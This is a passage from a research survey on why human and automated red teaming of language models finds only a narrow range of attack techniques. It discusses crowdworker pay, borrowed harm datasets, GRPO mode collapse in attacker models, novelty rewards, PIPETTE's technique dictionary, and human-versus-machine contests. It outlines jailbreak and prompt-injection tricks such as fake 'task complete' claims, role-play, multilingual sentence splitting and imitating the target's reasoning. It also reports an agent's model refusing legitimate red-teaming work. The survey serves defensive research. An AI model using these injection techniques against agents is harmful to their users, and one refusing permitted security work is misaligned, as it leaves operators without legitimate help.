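Anthropic paid Mechanical Turk workers $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, so they earned more per hour by finishing sooner. Some settled on a template in which they asked for an insulting word for a group that began with a particular letter, then changed the group and the letter. Each change added another attack to the collection but used the same technique.

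A bounty rewards successful attacks instead of volume. *IH-Challenge* (2026) describes a test in which 127 remote workers attacked OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini and a further-trained version of it. Besides base pay, they could earn a bounty, usually $510, which the organisers set for each combination of model and task type. The bounty seems to have made workers persistent. They made an average of 33 attempts per task against the original model and succeeded on 36.2% of tasks. Against the further-trained version, they made 52 attempts per task and succeeded on 11.7%. But the bounty rewarded any attack that worked, whether or not it was new, so testers had little reason to look for another trick while a familiar one still worked.

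STAR paid for time, so its testers gained nothing by rushing, though they gained nothing by being inventive either.

Short sessions push people towards easy targets. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer et al., 2024), a survey of earlier exercises, found that crowdsourced teams typically concentrated on risks where they could succeed quickly, and warned that more complex risks might go untested. Teams in the exercises it reviewed had between 30 minutes and two weeks.

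Time also limits which techniques red teamers can use. Anthropic's workers could finish a conversation in six minutes or less on average, and most conversations lasted one to four turns. STAR's conversations averaged 16 turns and took nearly 12 minutes each. An attack that gradually wins a model's cooperation over a dozen harmless-looking questions won't fit into four turns.

### Borrowed lists of harms

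Many researchers don't write their own attacks. They take them from public datasets, along with the choices that earlier researchers made.

Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who had created or reused red-teaming datasets. They searched public repositories for these datasets and related papers, ranked the people behind them by downloads, citations and similar measures, and invited 76. Of the 22 who accepted, 12 had built their own datasets and 10 had reused existing ones. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and two researchers coded the transcripts by theme. All 22 had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students. Only three worked in industry, so the study is a better guide to public datasets than to leading developers' private work.

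Some interviewees chose a dataset because little else existed at the time. Others chose one because earlier papers had used it, which allowed a fair comparison. Such comparisons are good scientific practice, but they mean that researchers keep testing the same attacks.

A large dataset with many harm labels may still lack variety. BeaverTails, a dataset from 2023, has 30,207 question-answer pairs and sorts harm into 14 categories. One interviewee who had used it said that it listed more than 100 harmful actions, but that most of the sentences reworked the same action. Another said that many of the 500 harmful requests in AdvBench, a popular dataset, differed only superficially. These are two users' impressions, and neither said how many entries were repetitive.

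People who reuse a dataset also inherit its definition of harm. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that their interviewees rarely challenged a dataset's definition. One removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because he disagreed with the labels. More typically, an interviewee considered his dataset representative because it had samples from every category in a published list of risks. This check can't detect harms that the list omits.

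Automatic filters can have the same effect. One researcher used a moderation tool to select adversarial prompts from a pool of conversations, and kept only those whose answers a second tool classed as harmful. An attack that neither tool recognised would have dropped out of the dataset, although developers need to see the attacks that such tools miss.

Red teamers can overlook harms even when they build a dataset from scratch. One team asked people about social stigmas and read papers about them, then kept only the stigmas that looked reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. None of the 22 interviewees had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science. Nineteen studied only single-turn attacks, in which the attacker sends one message. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite a study in which some models were 71% more vulnerable after a five-turn conversation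 in English. A single-turn dataset can therefore miss effective techniques as well as unfamiliar harms.

Users could help add to the list of harms, but *Organization Matters* (2025), another interview study, found that few red teamers drew on research about users when deciding which harms to look for. That fits the finding that red teamers' conversations rarely resembled those that users flagged.

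### The habits of individual writers

When a few people write most of a dataset, a model can learn their habits along with the task. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) showed this on ordinary language tests with BERT, a small language model of the time. One test, OpenBookQA, has 5,457 science questions by 84 writers. One writer contributed 24% of the questions, and BERT could learn to recognise that person's work quite reliably.

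Dividing questions at random normally puts the same writers in both the training set and the test set. When the researchers instead tested BERT only on writers who were absent from the training set, its accuracy on OpenBookQA was 12 to 23 percentage points lower. To check whether the unfamiliar writers had simply asked harder questions, the researchers took the most productive writers one at a time and moved 10% to 30% of that writer's questions from the test set to the training set, keeping the training set the same size. Accuracy on that writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points, so unfamiliar habits had caused much of the difficulty.

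A second dataset, with 132 writers, showed a similar recovery, though its initial losses were less consistent. A third, with 380 writers and more than 400,000 examples, showed little effect.

None of this involved attacks, and current models are far more capable than BERT. But a small group, about 50 people, also wrote most of the 2022 collection of attacks. A model trained on part of that collection and tested on a random sample of the rest may do well partly because it has already seen those people's favourite phrases and tricks. Geva and colleagues recommend testing on examples from writers who didn't contribute to the training data, which for attacks would mean keeping everything a test writer wrote out of training.

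### When do more people help?

Hiring more testers helps up to a point. Ganguli and colleagues noticed more variety in their collection of conversations than in an earlier one of about 5,000. They attributed this at least partly to their collection's larger size, though they did not measure variety.

Suppose each recruit independently has a 1% chance of thinking of a certain technique. The chance that at least one of 324 recruits thinks of it is 1 − 0.99³²⁴, or about 96%. If 50 people do nearly all the work, the chance that at least one of them thinks of it is only 39%. Spreading the work more evenly would therefore make the technique more likely to be found, even without new recruits.

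If the technique depends on something that nobody in the pool knows, even ten thousand recruits have no chance of finding it. Real cases mostly fall between these extremes, because people who share a recruitment site, a brief and a pay scheme tend to miss the same things. Weidinger and colleagues similarly object that simply collecting more attacks is expensive and may only bring more people to the same weakness.

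New techniques are more likely to come from testers who know something the others don't. Anthropic's staff found role-play after hundreds of crowdworkers had missed it, perhaps because they understood that a model trained to be helpful would tend to play along. Ganguli and colleagues thought that more experts in particular fields might have produced the missing attacks on code. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed a researcher in South Korea who described splitting a sentence into phrases and putting each into a different language, which could defeat a model that was safe in any single language. A tester who speaks only English is unlikely to write that attack.

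Better instructions can also help the same people find new harms. STAR combined race and gender at random, which revealed that the model was more likely to produce stereotypes about some women of colour than about white men. Neither race nor gender alone made a significant difference, so testers who examined them separately could have missed the pattern. The harm was new, but the testers may have found it with ordinary techniques.

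A developer could pay red teamers specifically for new techniques. Weidinger and colleagues cite 2015 research on rewarding people for finding a model's unknown weaknesses, but wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet applied the idea to human red teaming of generative AI. In 2026, the bounty in *IH-Challenge* still paid for any attack that worked.

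## Why do automated attackers settle on a few techniques?

Most automated attackers train on a reward with the same flaw as that bounty. They earn as much reward for the hundredth use of a trick as for the first, which makes mode collapse hard to avoid.

### How the reward narrows the attacks

PISmith, RL-Hammer and many other attackers learn by group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which favours attacks that score above the average of their group. A candidate with reward r (1 for success, 0 for failure) gets an advantage of

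A = (r − μ) / σ

where μ is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation. The larger the advantage, the harder training pushes the attacker towards that candidate. A negative advantage pushes it away.

Suppose an attacker generates a group of eight injections. Six succeed by claiming that the agent has already finished the user's task, one succeeds with a new technique, and one fails. The average reward is 7/8, or 0.875, and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so each success gets an advantage of about 0.38 and the failure gets about −2.65. The new technique gets the same advantage as each use of the old one, but the old one appears six times, so it is reinforced six times as much in total.

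A toy model shows this effect on the attacker's choices. Suppose the attacker has one adjustable weight for each of the three options (old trick, new technique, failed attack) and chooses each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its weight. It starts with the group's proportions of 75%, 12.5% and 12.5%. Each weight then changes by a tenth of its option's total advantage. The probability of the old trick rises to 80.6%, and that of the new technique falls to 11.1%, although the new technique has never failed. A real language model is far more complicated, but the same pressure applies whenever a common success and a rare one receive equal credit.

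Early luck matters too. If only one attack in a group of eight succeeds, its advantage is 2.65, seven times what each success earned above, so whatever works first gets a strong push. Once all eight succeed, σ is zero and every candidate gets an advantage of zero. The reward then does nothing to bring back the techniques that the attacker has dropped. (Some set-ups add a small penalty for drifting from the original model, which pulls weakly the other way.)

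### How far do attackers narrow?

Two studies from November 2026 by Chris Tava of Microsoft measured the effect. The earlier one, *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to write jailbreaks against Phi-4-mini, a smaller model, and rewarded it only for success. The study had three runs, each with 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates.

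After each update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests it had not trained on. Software converted each attack into an embedding, a list of numbers that is closer to another text's embedding when the two texts have similar meanings. Tava averaged the distances between attacks on the same request and divided the result by the untrained attacker's average. This ratio is the share of its original diversity that the attacker has retained.

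At the final check, the three runs had retained 63%, 61% and 63%. The 95% intervals were 57% to 70%, 54% to 68%, and 57% to 70%, though they cover only the variation between requests. Before training, the attacker's first attack succeeded on at most one of the 26 requests, but by the end it succeeded on 85%, 58% and 77% of them.

The runs agree closely, but part of the measured loss comes from attack length. The attacks grew longer during training, and longer attacks had embeddings that were closer together even before training began. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, the runs retained 71%, 68% and 72%, with intervals reaching up to 84%. Tava also chose when to end training after seeing some of the results, which can make the intervals look more certain than they are.

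In two of the runs, diversity rose to 141% and 166% of its starting level before it fell. A developer who checked the attacker after one or two updates might have concluded that training was making its attacks more varied.

The attacker's favourite technique also changed during training. Software sorted the successful attacks into seven families by their similarity to short descriptions. The untrained attackers had only 20 successes between them, of which 65% asked for the harmful content in another format, such as a list or a translation, and none used a hypothetical or fictional frame. Of the 5,616 successes in the last three updates of all the runs, 63% used hypothetical framing and 16% changed the format. But the runs ended differently. One had 79% of its successes in a single family, while another spread them over four families and lost just as much diversity by the embedding measure.

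In a follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) looked for the cause by comparing three set-ups, running each once with the same models and starting seed.

| Set-up | Diversity retained after 12 attacker updates | After 24 updates | 95% interval after 24 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defender also trains | 89.1% | 55.2% | 49.3% to 61.0% |
| Defender stays fixed | 49.6% | 51.9% | 46.5% to 57.8% |
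| Defender trains, attacker learns at half speed | 99.5% | 70.5% | 63.1% to 78.2% |

The attacker narrowed to a few techniques even when the defender never changed, so the narrowing doesn't depend on a defender that blocks one technique after another. Training the defender seems to have delayed the narrowing by about six updates. But each set-up was run only once, so chance could explain some of the differences. The first two set-ups were identical until after the second attacker update, and by then their diversity already differed by 16 percentage points.

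Tava also rechecked the records of the three earlier runs. In all 72 attacker updates, the successful attacks were closer together than the full set of valid attacks for the same requests. Rewarding success alone therefore favoured a narrower set of attacks from the first update.

The takeover is clearest in the attacks' opening words. In the run where the defender also trained, the most common four-word opening appeared in 7% to 16% of attacks between the seventh and eleventh updates, and in 83% to 88% in the last four updates. Late in training, attacks with that opening succeeded in 62% of attempts, and attacks without it succeeded in 52%. The attacker had almost stopped writing attacks without that opening even though they worked about half the time, so a defender trained on its output would rarely see them.

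All the set-ups used the same reward, so the study doesn't prove that the reward causes the narrowing. It does show that the narrowing arises somewhere between scoring one batch of attacks and writing the next. Both studies also used the same two models and the same automated judge.

### Different words, same technique

The obvious remedy is to reward the attacker for variety, which requires a way to measure it. Word overlap, which counts the short sequences of words that two attacks share, requires the least computation. Embedding distance compares the attacks' overall meaning, and an entropy bonus rewards the attacker for choosing each next word less predictably.

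All of these measure the text of an attack, and two very different texts can use the same technique. For example, an attacker might tell a travel assistant that the booking is complete and its next job is to email the itinerary to a stranger. In another injection, the attacker might tell a banking assistant that the report is filed and its next job is to make a transfer. The two injections share few words and concern different subjects, but both work by claiming that the user's task is over. He and colleagues point out that names, addresses and account numbers dominate such comparisons, so the same trick can look new every time the task changes.

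An attacker can exploit this during training. RL-Hammer's developers tried rewards based on word overlap and on embedding distance. According to He and colleagues, the developers reported that the attacker earned these rewards by changing capitalization, rewording sentences or putting irrelevant text in front of the attack, while keeping the same technique. PISmith's entropy bonus shrinks once the group's average success passes a threshold, so the attacker loses much of its incentive to explore as soon as it finds something that works.

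Word overlap can also miss a collapse altogether. In the follow-up study, Tava compared the three-word sequences in attacks on the same request. By this measure, diversity stayed between 98% and 104% of its value at the first update, while the embedding measure fell by up to half. The attacks shared so few sequences from the start that the measure could hardly rise, and it did not detect a shared opening followed by varied text.

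Embeddings and family labels can also give conflicting measures of how varied an attacker is. In one of the three earlier runs, the successful attacks became more evenly spread across families, while the average embedding distance between attacks of the same family on the same request fell from 0.208 to 0.130. Both measures may be right, since an attacker can use more families while finding fewer ways to carry out each.

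Two attacks are meaningfully different for adversarial training if training a model to resist one doesn't teach it to resist the other, and none of these measures tests for that.

### Techniques the attacker never tries

Training can reinforce only the attacks that an attacker model writes, and some models refuse to write them. He et al. found that models with ordinary safety training often decline to write injections, so their adaptive tests used versions of two Qwen models modified to remove their tendency to refuse. OpenAI used an internal "helpful-only" model as the attacker in some of its smaller experiments.

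The problem also affects agents that run a whole red-teaming exercise. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes an agent from the security company Dreadnode that chooses attacks from a toolkit, runs them and scores the results. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, who helped write the company's paper on the agent, said that the underlying model sometimes refused legitimate work because it classified the operator's goal as harmful. Dreadnode therefore used Moonshot AI's Kimi 2.5 model as both attacker and judge.

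Such refusals are most common on sensitive subjects such as self-harm and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The collection may therefore contain the fewest attacks on subjects where a successful jailbreak would do the most damage. Researchers sometimes reduce coverage of these subjects further for good reasons, as Tava did by excluding chemical and biological requests.

Refusals don't explain the narrowing in Tava's runs, however. In the three-run study, Tava counted an attack as invalid if it began with a stock refusal or had an unsuitable length. At most 2.9% of the attacks in any test of a trained attacker were invalid.

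A willing attacker can still neglect a technique, as the general attacker did with turn injection in the test on Gemini 3.8 Flash. If both attackers in that test faced the same scenarios, then in at least 24% of those scenarios turn injection worked and the general attacker found nothing.

Automated attackers probably settle on a few techniques because a general attacker has to divide its attempts. An attacker that splits 150 attempts equally among ten techniques has 15 for each, so it will rarely succeed with a technique that usually takes 40 attempts to get right. An attacker that follows early results may do even worse, because it will drop that technique after a few failures and spend its remaining attempts on something that looked promising sooner.

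A developer can avoid this by running a separate search for each technique, as AUTOPI does when it works through a list of attack families. But ten searches of 150 attempts each take ten times as many attempts as one search, and the developer must already know which techniques to list.

### Rewards for novelty

In 2024, Hong and colleagues introduced curiosity-driven red teaming, which gives the attacker a bonus for attacks unlike its earlier ones. Calculating the bonus takes little compute and doesn't require a list of techniques. But if attacks count as different because of their wording or embeddings, the attacker can earn the bonus with superficial changes.

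A later comparison found little benefit from a novelty bonus. In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) used several methods to train a small attacker model, with a safety classifier supplying the reward. They then trained four small chat models to refuse each attacker's successful prompts, and attacked those chat models with a range of red-teaming methods. Without this training, the chat models resisted 39.6% of attacks on average. They resisted 81.5% after training on prompts from REINFORCE, a standard reward-seeking method, and 82.9% after training on prompts from a method with a novelty bonus.

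The 1.4-point difference is smaller than the variation between repeated runs, which was about three points for each method. The two attackers also used different learning algorithms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the bonus's effect. Still, it provides no evidence that the bonus helped the defender much.

An attacker can also learn to sample attacks in proportion to their reward instead of always seeking the highest. GFlowNets, a family of training methods, work this way. In the same comparison, they brought the chat models' resistance to 91.0%. But they too settled on whatever paid early. Yun and colleagues print three prompts from one such attacker, and all three ask how to find out where somebody lives. (They chose these prompts to illustrate the problem, so the prompts don't show how common it was.)

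### Archives that keep one attack of each kind

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan and colleagues, 2024) took a different approach, applying quality-diversity search to attacks on language models. The program keeps an archive of attacks arranged as a grid. One side might list kinds of harm and the other attack styles, so each cell stands for one combination. The program picks an attack from the archive, has a language model alter it, and works out which cell the new version belongs in. It keeps the new version only if it beats the attack already in that cell.

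A strong attack in one cell can't replace a weaker one in another, so the archive doesn't collapse onto a few techniques the way a trained attacker does. But two attacks count as different only if they fall into different categories on the grid's axes, and people usually write those categories. A technique that nobody listed has no cell of its own, so it has to compete in whichever cell the program assigns it to, and it may lose to a more polished version of a familiar technique.

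Archives remain useful against newer models. Genetic Search, the adaptive attacker that He and colleagues use for testing, keeps a grid archive of attacks, while Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) discards low-scoring candidates as it goes. He and colleagues gave each attacker about 250 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Genetic Search broke OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B in 92.5% of scenarios, and TAP broke it in 50.0%. Against Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 70.0% and 40.0%. Keeping weak candidates may explain part of the difference, though the two searches also differ in other ways.

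The main drawback of both searches is the number of attempts they need. Running them on a full set of 420 scenarios could take 209,160 runs of the agent for each defence tested. He and colleagues consider this impractical for producing thousands of training attacks. A trained attacker needs fewer attempts to produce them because it can reuse on one task what it learned on another.

### Many defenders, or one that keeps changing

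Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI changed the attacker's target instead of its reward. They trained GPT-Red by self-play, in which the attacker and its defenders learn at the same time. Each round begins with a task, a defender, a goal for the attacker and a place where the attacker may write, such as the body of an email. GPT-Red tries attacks on the defender, sees how it responds, and submits one final attack.

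The training program checks that this version follows the rules and gives no reward if it doesn't. The defender then resumes its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal, and the defender earns one if it resists and completes the user's task. Both models then learn from the result.

In preliminary experiments with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues responded by training it against many defenders, including some that were highly robust to particular kinds of attack. An attack that beats one defender may fail against another, so the attacker does better if it first looks for the weakness of the defender it faces.

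To see whether this worked, they trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine fixed defenders and tried the attacks it found for each one on the other eight. The attacks didn't always transfer, which suggests that the attacker was adapting to its targets. This is weaker evidence that its techniques varied, because an attack can fail on a second model just because its wording was suited to the first. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red's attacks are diverse, but they base this on reading samples and don't measure it.

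Here, attacks count as different if they work on different defenders. The advantage is that rewording an attack earns no reward unless it helps against the current target. But a single attack that beats every defender still gets the full reward each time, and GPT-Red found one that comes close. This attack imitates the target's own reasoning and works reliably against a wide range of models.

The method also takes a lot of computing power. Training GPT-Red used roughly as much as the reinforcement-learning stage of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. The method also needs defenders with different weaknesses. A large developer can use its older models, but a small developer may not have enough of them.

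A single defender can have a similar effect if it learns quickly enough. In a smaller self-play experiment at OpenAI, the attacker's success rate dipped each time the defender learned to resist its current approach and recovered when the attacker found another. The attacker made simple attempts to override instructions early in training and imitated the target's reasoning only later.

Yun and colleagues' method, Active Attacks, periodically trains the target model to refuse the successful prompts collected so far. It also resets the attacker to its original state and clears the record of past attacks it learns from. The old prompts no longer succeed, and the reset attacker no longer favors the techniques it had learned. The method keeps the prompts from every round and trains the final model on all of them.

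Adding this method to a GFlowNet attacker raised the chat models' average resistance from 91.0% to 99.7% and took 6% more computation. The researchers also tested each attacker against the model trained on the other's prompts. The Active Attacks attacker succeeded in 31.28% of attempts against the model trained on the ordinary GFlowNet's prompts, while the ordinary attacker succeeded in only 0.07% of attempts in the reverse test. Among these remedies, Active Attacks defines "different" in the way closest to what adversarial training needs, because it rewards an attack only if it works on a model already trained on the earlier ones.

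In Tava's follow-up, by contrast, training the defender delayed the narrowing but didn't prevent it, probably because the defender learned less. Each defender update used at most 64 successful attacks and took about 12 training steps, and the attacker was still succeeding in 57% to 65% of attempts at the end. The pattern it used most kept working throughout, and nobody reset the attacker.

Yun and colleagues sort their example prompts by kind of harm, such as privacy, violence or hatred. The examples differ mainly in subject, and several are plain questions with no disguise. An attacker that moves from one harm to the next helps fill gaps in a list of harms. The same method might also uncover new techniques, but counting harm categories doesn't measure that.

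### A dictionary of techniques

The new attacker in *PIPETTE*, which supplied the third and most useful collection, earns its bonus for new techniques rather than new wording. The program builds a dictionary of the techniques found during training and uses it to tell which ones are new.

A small language model first reads each successful injection and describes how it redirects the agent. The description leaves out task details, so attacks on a bank account and a travel booking can have the same description. An attack that combines several techniques can have several descriptions.

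The program then converts the descriptions into embeddings and looks for a small set of components from which it can rebuild them all. If X holds the embeddings, D the components and Γ the amount of each component in each description, it minimises

½ ‖X − DΓ‖² + α ‖Γ‖₁

The first term measures how badly the components reproduce the descriptions. The second penalises descriptions that need many components, so each description ends up as a mixture of a few. He and colleagues used 32 components, including one for false signals that the current task is complete and another for instructions disguised as items on the agent's own to-do list.

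When a new attack succeeds, the program finds the components that best match its description and passes the top five to a larger language model. This grader rates from 1 to 5 how fully they account for the attack. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and averaged if the attack has several descriptions, the rating becomes the explainability score, ES. The coverage reward is

r_cov = Φ × (1 − ES)

where Φ is 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. A familiar trick has an ES near 1 and earns almost nothing extra, however unusual its wording. A failed attack earns no bonus either, so the attacker can't profit from strange but useless text.

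In the group of eight, suppose the old trick has an ES of 1 and the new technique has an ES of 0.25. The new technique receives a coverage reward of 0.75, and the other seven attacks receive none. PIPETTE calculates a separate advantage for each reward and gives coverage half the weight of success. The new technique then has a combined advantage of about 1.70, which is more than the six copies of the old trick have together (about 0.19 each, or 1.13 in total). In the toy model, the new technique's probability rises from 12.5% to 13.7%, whereas it fell to 11.1% with the ordinary reward.

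The dictionary has to change during training, or the attacker could find one technique missing from it and keep repeating it. Every 25 steps, the program rebuilds the dictionary with the descriptions of attacks that scored below 0.5. It also keeps the older descriptions, so the attacker can't earn a bonus by returning to an earlier technique.

He and colleagues used this score to judge how well each collection accounted for the unseen ChatInject attacks. With Qwen3-4B as the target, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, while the new attacker's reached about 0.60. With Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were about 0.35 and 0.77.

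The drops in PISmith's score exposed a weakness in the measure, because a collection that only grows can't lose techniques. He and colleagues suggest that repeated techniques took up more and more of the dictionary. If so, the score reflects how prominent a technique is in the collection as well as whether it is there. The comparison also relies on a single family of unseen attacks.

The dictionary's notion of "different" is close to a difference in attack technique, but it depends on the judgement of language models. An attacker might still make a familiar trick seem new to the model that describes it or the one that grades it. The method also takes more compute than a simple novelty bonus because both models process the successful attacks throughout the attacker's training, though the finished agent doesn't need either model.

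For their final tests, He and colleagues combined the new attacker's collection with a new method of training the agent. In this method, the agent reasons about whether each action serves the user's request and receives feedback on individual words as well as on the outcome. The table shows the share of 40 scenarios in which Genetic Search succeeded.

| Agent | Before PIPETTE | With another trained defence | With PIPETTE |
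| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 12.5% (Meta-SecAlign) | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 30.0% (SecOPD) | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | not tested | 10.0% |

OpenAI had already trained GPT-OSS-20B to put trusted instructions first. TAP did worse than Genetic Search against all of these agents and broke those trained with PIPETTE in at most 5.0% of scenarios. The trained agents also remained useful when no attack was present. Qwen3.6-27B completed 92.8% of its ordinary tasks, down from 93.8% before training, and Llama-3.1-8B completed about one percentage point more than before.

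These results are strong for the whole system, but like the ablation, they don't show how much the dictionary contributed. The searches also used an attacker model with only four billion parameters, and a stronger one might have succeeded more often.

PIPETTE also makes only one pass. The attacker trains against the original agent, and the agent then trains on what the attacker found. This would miss any weakness that appears only in the hardened agent. A second pass might be hard to start, because an attacker that almost never succeeds against the hardened agent has very little to learn from.

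## Do people or machines find more kinds of attack?

Studies that compare human and automated red teamers usually measure how often each side succeeds. A developer collecting attacks for adversarial training has more use for the number of different techniques each side can make work, and the two measures can disagree. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment with ASPIRE, an automated red-teaming system, in which one version of the search only exploited what had already worked and another only explored. The exploiting version had the higher attack success rate, 45.5% to 40.0%, but found just 24 unique vulnerabilities, while the exploring version found 81. (A vulnerability here is a combination of method, consequence and environment, so the 81 don't all use different techniques.)

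Tests with *OpenRT* (2026), an open-source red-teaming framework, showed a similar split between success and variety. A method called Mousetrap succeeded 97.5% of the time against GPT-5.2, but its attacks closely resembled one another. TreeAttack's attacks were far more varied and succeeded 11.0% of the time.

Comparing people with machines is also fair only if both get similar time, money and access to the target, which they rarely do.

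### GPT-Red and the 2025 contest

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios from a public prompt-injection contest that Gray Swan ran in late 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest, which lasted three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes. In it, 464 people with varying levels of experience attacked 13 models in scenarios involving tools, coding and computer use. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user in its reply.

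Contestants made 271,588 attempts and succeeded in 8,648, or 3.2%. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 50 most active contestants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so the results mostly reflect what a small group could do.

OpenAI later ran GPT-Red in its own replica of the contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. According to OpenAI's July 2026 announcement, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

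It isn't clear what the 13% counts. The announcement calls it a share of scenarios, but in the contest itself, people broke even the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, in 35% of scenarios, and no model had a lower figure. The 13% doesn't match the contest's success rate per attempt either, since that was at most 8.5% for any model. The technical paper calls the measure an average attack success rate, so the 13% may be an average over individual human attacks. If so, OpenAI compared a typical human attack with the one that GPT-Red chose after trying out several. (The replica may also have used a different selection of scenarios.)

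Contestants could read the conversation leading up to the injection, knew which action the agent had to take, and saw how it responded to each attempt. GPT-Red could query its target too, and its set-up could supply more detail: a record of everything the target did, the probabilities the target assigned to each piece of text, and feedback from models acting as judges. GPT-Red could also write code to generate and combine attacks.

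Access to the target explains part of GPT-Red's advantage. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had not trained specially as an attacker, did about as well as the human average when it wrote a single attack without that access. Its success rate rose considerably once it could query the target, and GPT-Red did better still.

OpenAI did not match the human contestants and GPT-Red on time, money or number of queries. Contestants chose which models to attack and for how long, and averaged about 585 attempts each across all models and scenarios. GPT-5.1 was not in the contest until the second main wave. GPT-Red concentrated on GPT-5.1, and had already trained against other GPT-5 models with a very large computing budget. The human results are also dated, because Gray Swan has held several more rounds in 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*.

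Even so, a gap of 71 percentage points is good evidence that GPT-Red succeeds more often than a typical contestant when the scenario and goal are fixed. The comparison did not count how many techniques each used, and Wallace and colleagues warn that people may still find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses.

### How much of the advantage is persistence?

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, studied 1,674 users of Crucible, a free site where people practise attacking AI systems. Between February 2024 and March 2025, these users made 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden string of text, and 1.97% of the attempts succeeded. Counting each user's work on each challenge once, users who automated at least part of their work eventually solved the challenge 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6%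 for those who worked only by hand.

Automation here generally means that a person used a program to send attempts, so a human still decided what to try. Mulla and colleagues were therefore comparing people who used scripts with people who didn't, and that comparison provides little evidence about how an attacker model such as GPT-Red would do.

The study did not match the number of attempts, which averaged 472.5 in automated sessions and 8.0 in manual ones. An attacker with a 1.97% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in eight independent attempts about 15% of the time, and almost certainly in 472. Real attempts aren't independent, and many users came back for more sessions, but the difference in attempts is large enough to account for the automated sessions' whole advantage.

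The way Mulla and colleagues identified automation makes this problem worse. They labelled a session automated if it had more than 1,000 requests and manual if it had ten or fewer, then used a trained classifier and language models to help sort the rest. The classifier relied most on the number of requests. Someone who gave up after three attempts would therefore count as a manual failure, while a very persistent person typing by hand might count as automated. They acknowledge that they probably labelled some manual sessions as automated.

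Users also chose their own methods. People who can write a script may be better attackers to begin with, which would exaggerate the benefit of automation. But few people write a script for a puzzle they can solve in two minutes, so automated attacks may have faced harder puzzles, which could understate that benefit. This also helps explain why successful manual attacks took a median of 1.5 minutes and automated ones 11.6.

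Automation did better on most challenges. On one called librarian, however, 41% of people working by hand succeeded, compared with 25% of those using automation, although that 25% was only about four people. On two others, popcorn and deeptweak, nobody working by hand succeeded, while about half of those using automation did. Mulla and colleagues conclude that automation suits systematic searching and that people sometimes do better when a task calls for a creative leap. One script tried variations on a query and got a database's hidden contents on its 614th attempt. In another challenge, a person succeeded on the 12th attempt by turning the request into a riddle.

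The timings fit this explanation less well, because manual users were faster on some of the challenges that the researchers class as systematic searching. The researchers did not count how many different techniques worked for either group.

### People and automated search against the same defences

Nasr and colleagues ran a closer comparison as part of their attack on 12 published defences. More than 500 people entered a contest with $20,000 in prizes, and 29 of its scenarios were also used to test an automated search. In this search, a language model repeatedly rewrote earlier attacks using feedback from the target, with up to 800 queries per scenario.

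The search succeeded in 69% of the 29 scenarios, and at least one person succeeded in every one. This comparison is between a single run of the search and the combined efforts of up to several hundred people on each scenario. Nasr and colleagues expect the search to do much better with several independent runs, because its results varied a lot.

Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the automated search, which beat the other two people. A skilled individual and an automated search therefore did about equally well, and a crowd did better than either.

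As a group, the contestants needed fewer queries than the search to reach a given success rate. They also had less information in some ways. They didn't know whether a defence was in place, while the search received the confidence score of any detector it was trying to evade. But Nasr and colleagues didn't match the time or money spent on the two approaches, and the contestants put more effort into some scenarios than others.

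The prizes may have affected which techniques people used. Contestants earned $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge and lost points for length. Nasr and colleagues meant these rules to encourage innovation. The rules gave people a reason to keep improving an attack that already worked, but discouraged techniques that need a lot of text, such as an elaborate fictional setting.

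### An older comparison with long conversations

Before 2025, the difference between human and automated attacks was sometimes much larger. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested four defences on a small Llama model. The data-labelling company Scale AI supplied experienced red teamers, most of whom had tested at least three leading language models. Up to three people worked on each of 240 harmful requests, and each person had 30 minutes per request.

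Against the three defences that the researchers could test directly, people's success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. But people could hold a conversation, while each automated attack had to succeed with a single message. About 92% of the successful human jailbreaks used more than one turn. Two of the automated attacks had the advantage of being able to read the model's internal values.

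Li and colleagues urge caution in comparing the two success rates. The gap they found mainly reflects a difference in settings, because few automated attacks at the time used several turns. Developers have since built many that do, and GPT-Red trained on some multi-turn attacks, so the 2024 figures are weak evidence about today's attackers.

The researchers also had people label each successful jailbreak with its main tactic. They didn't label the automated attacks this way, so again only the success rates can be compared.

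### Counting techniques instead of successes

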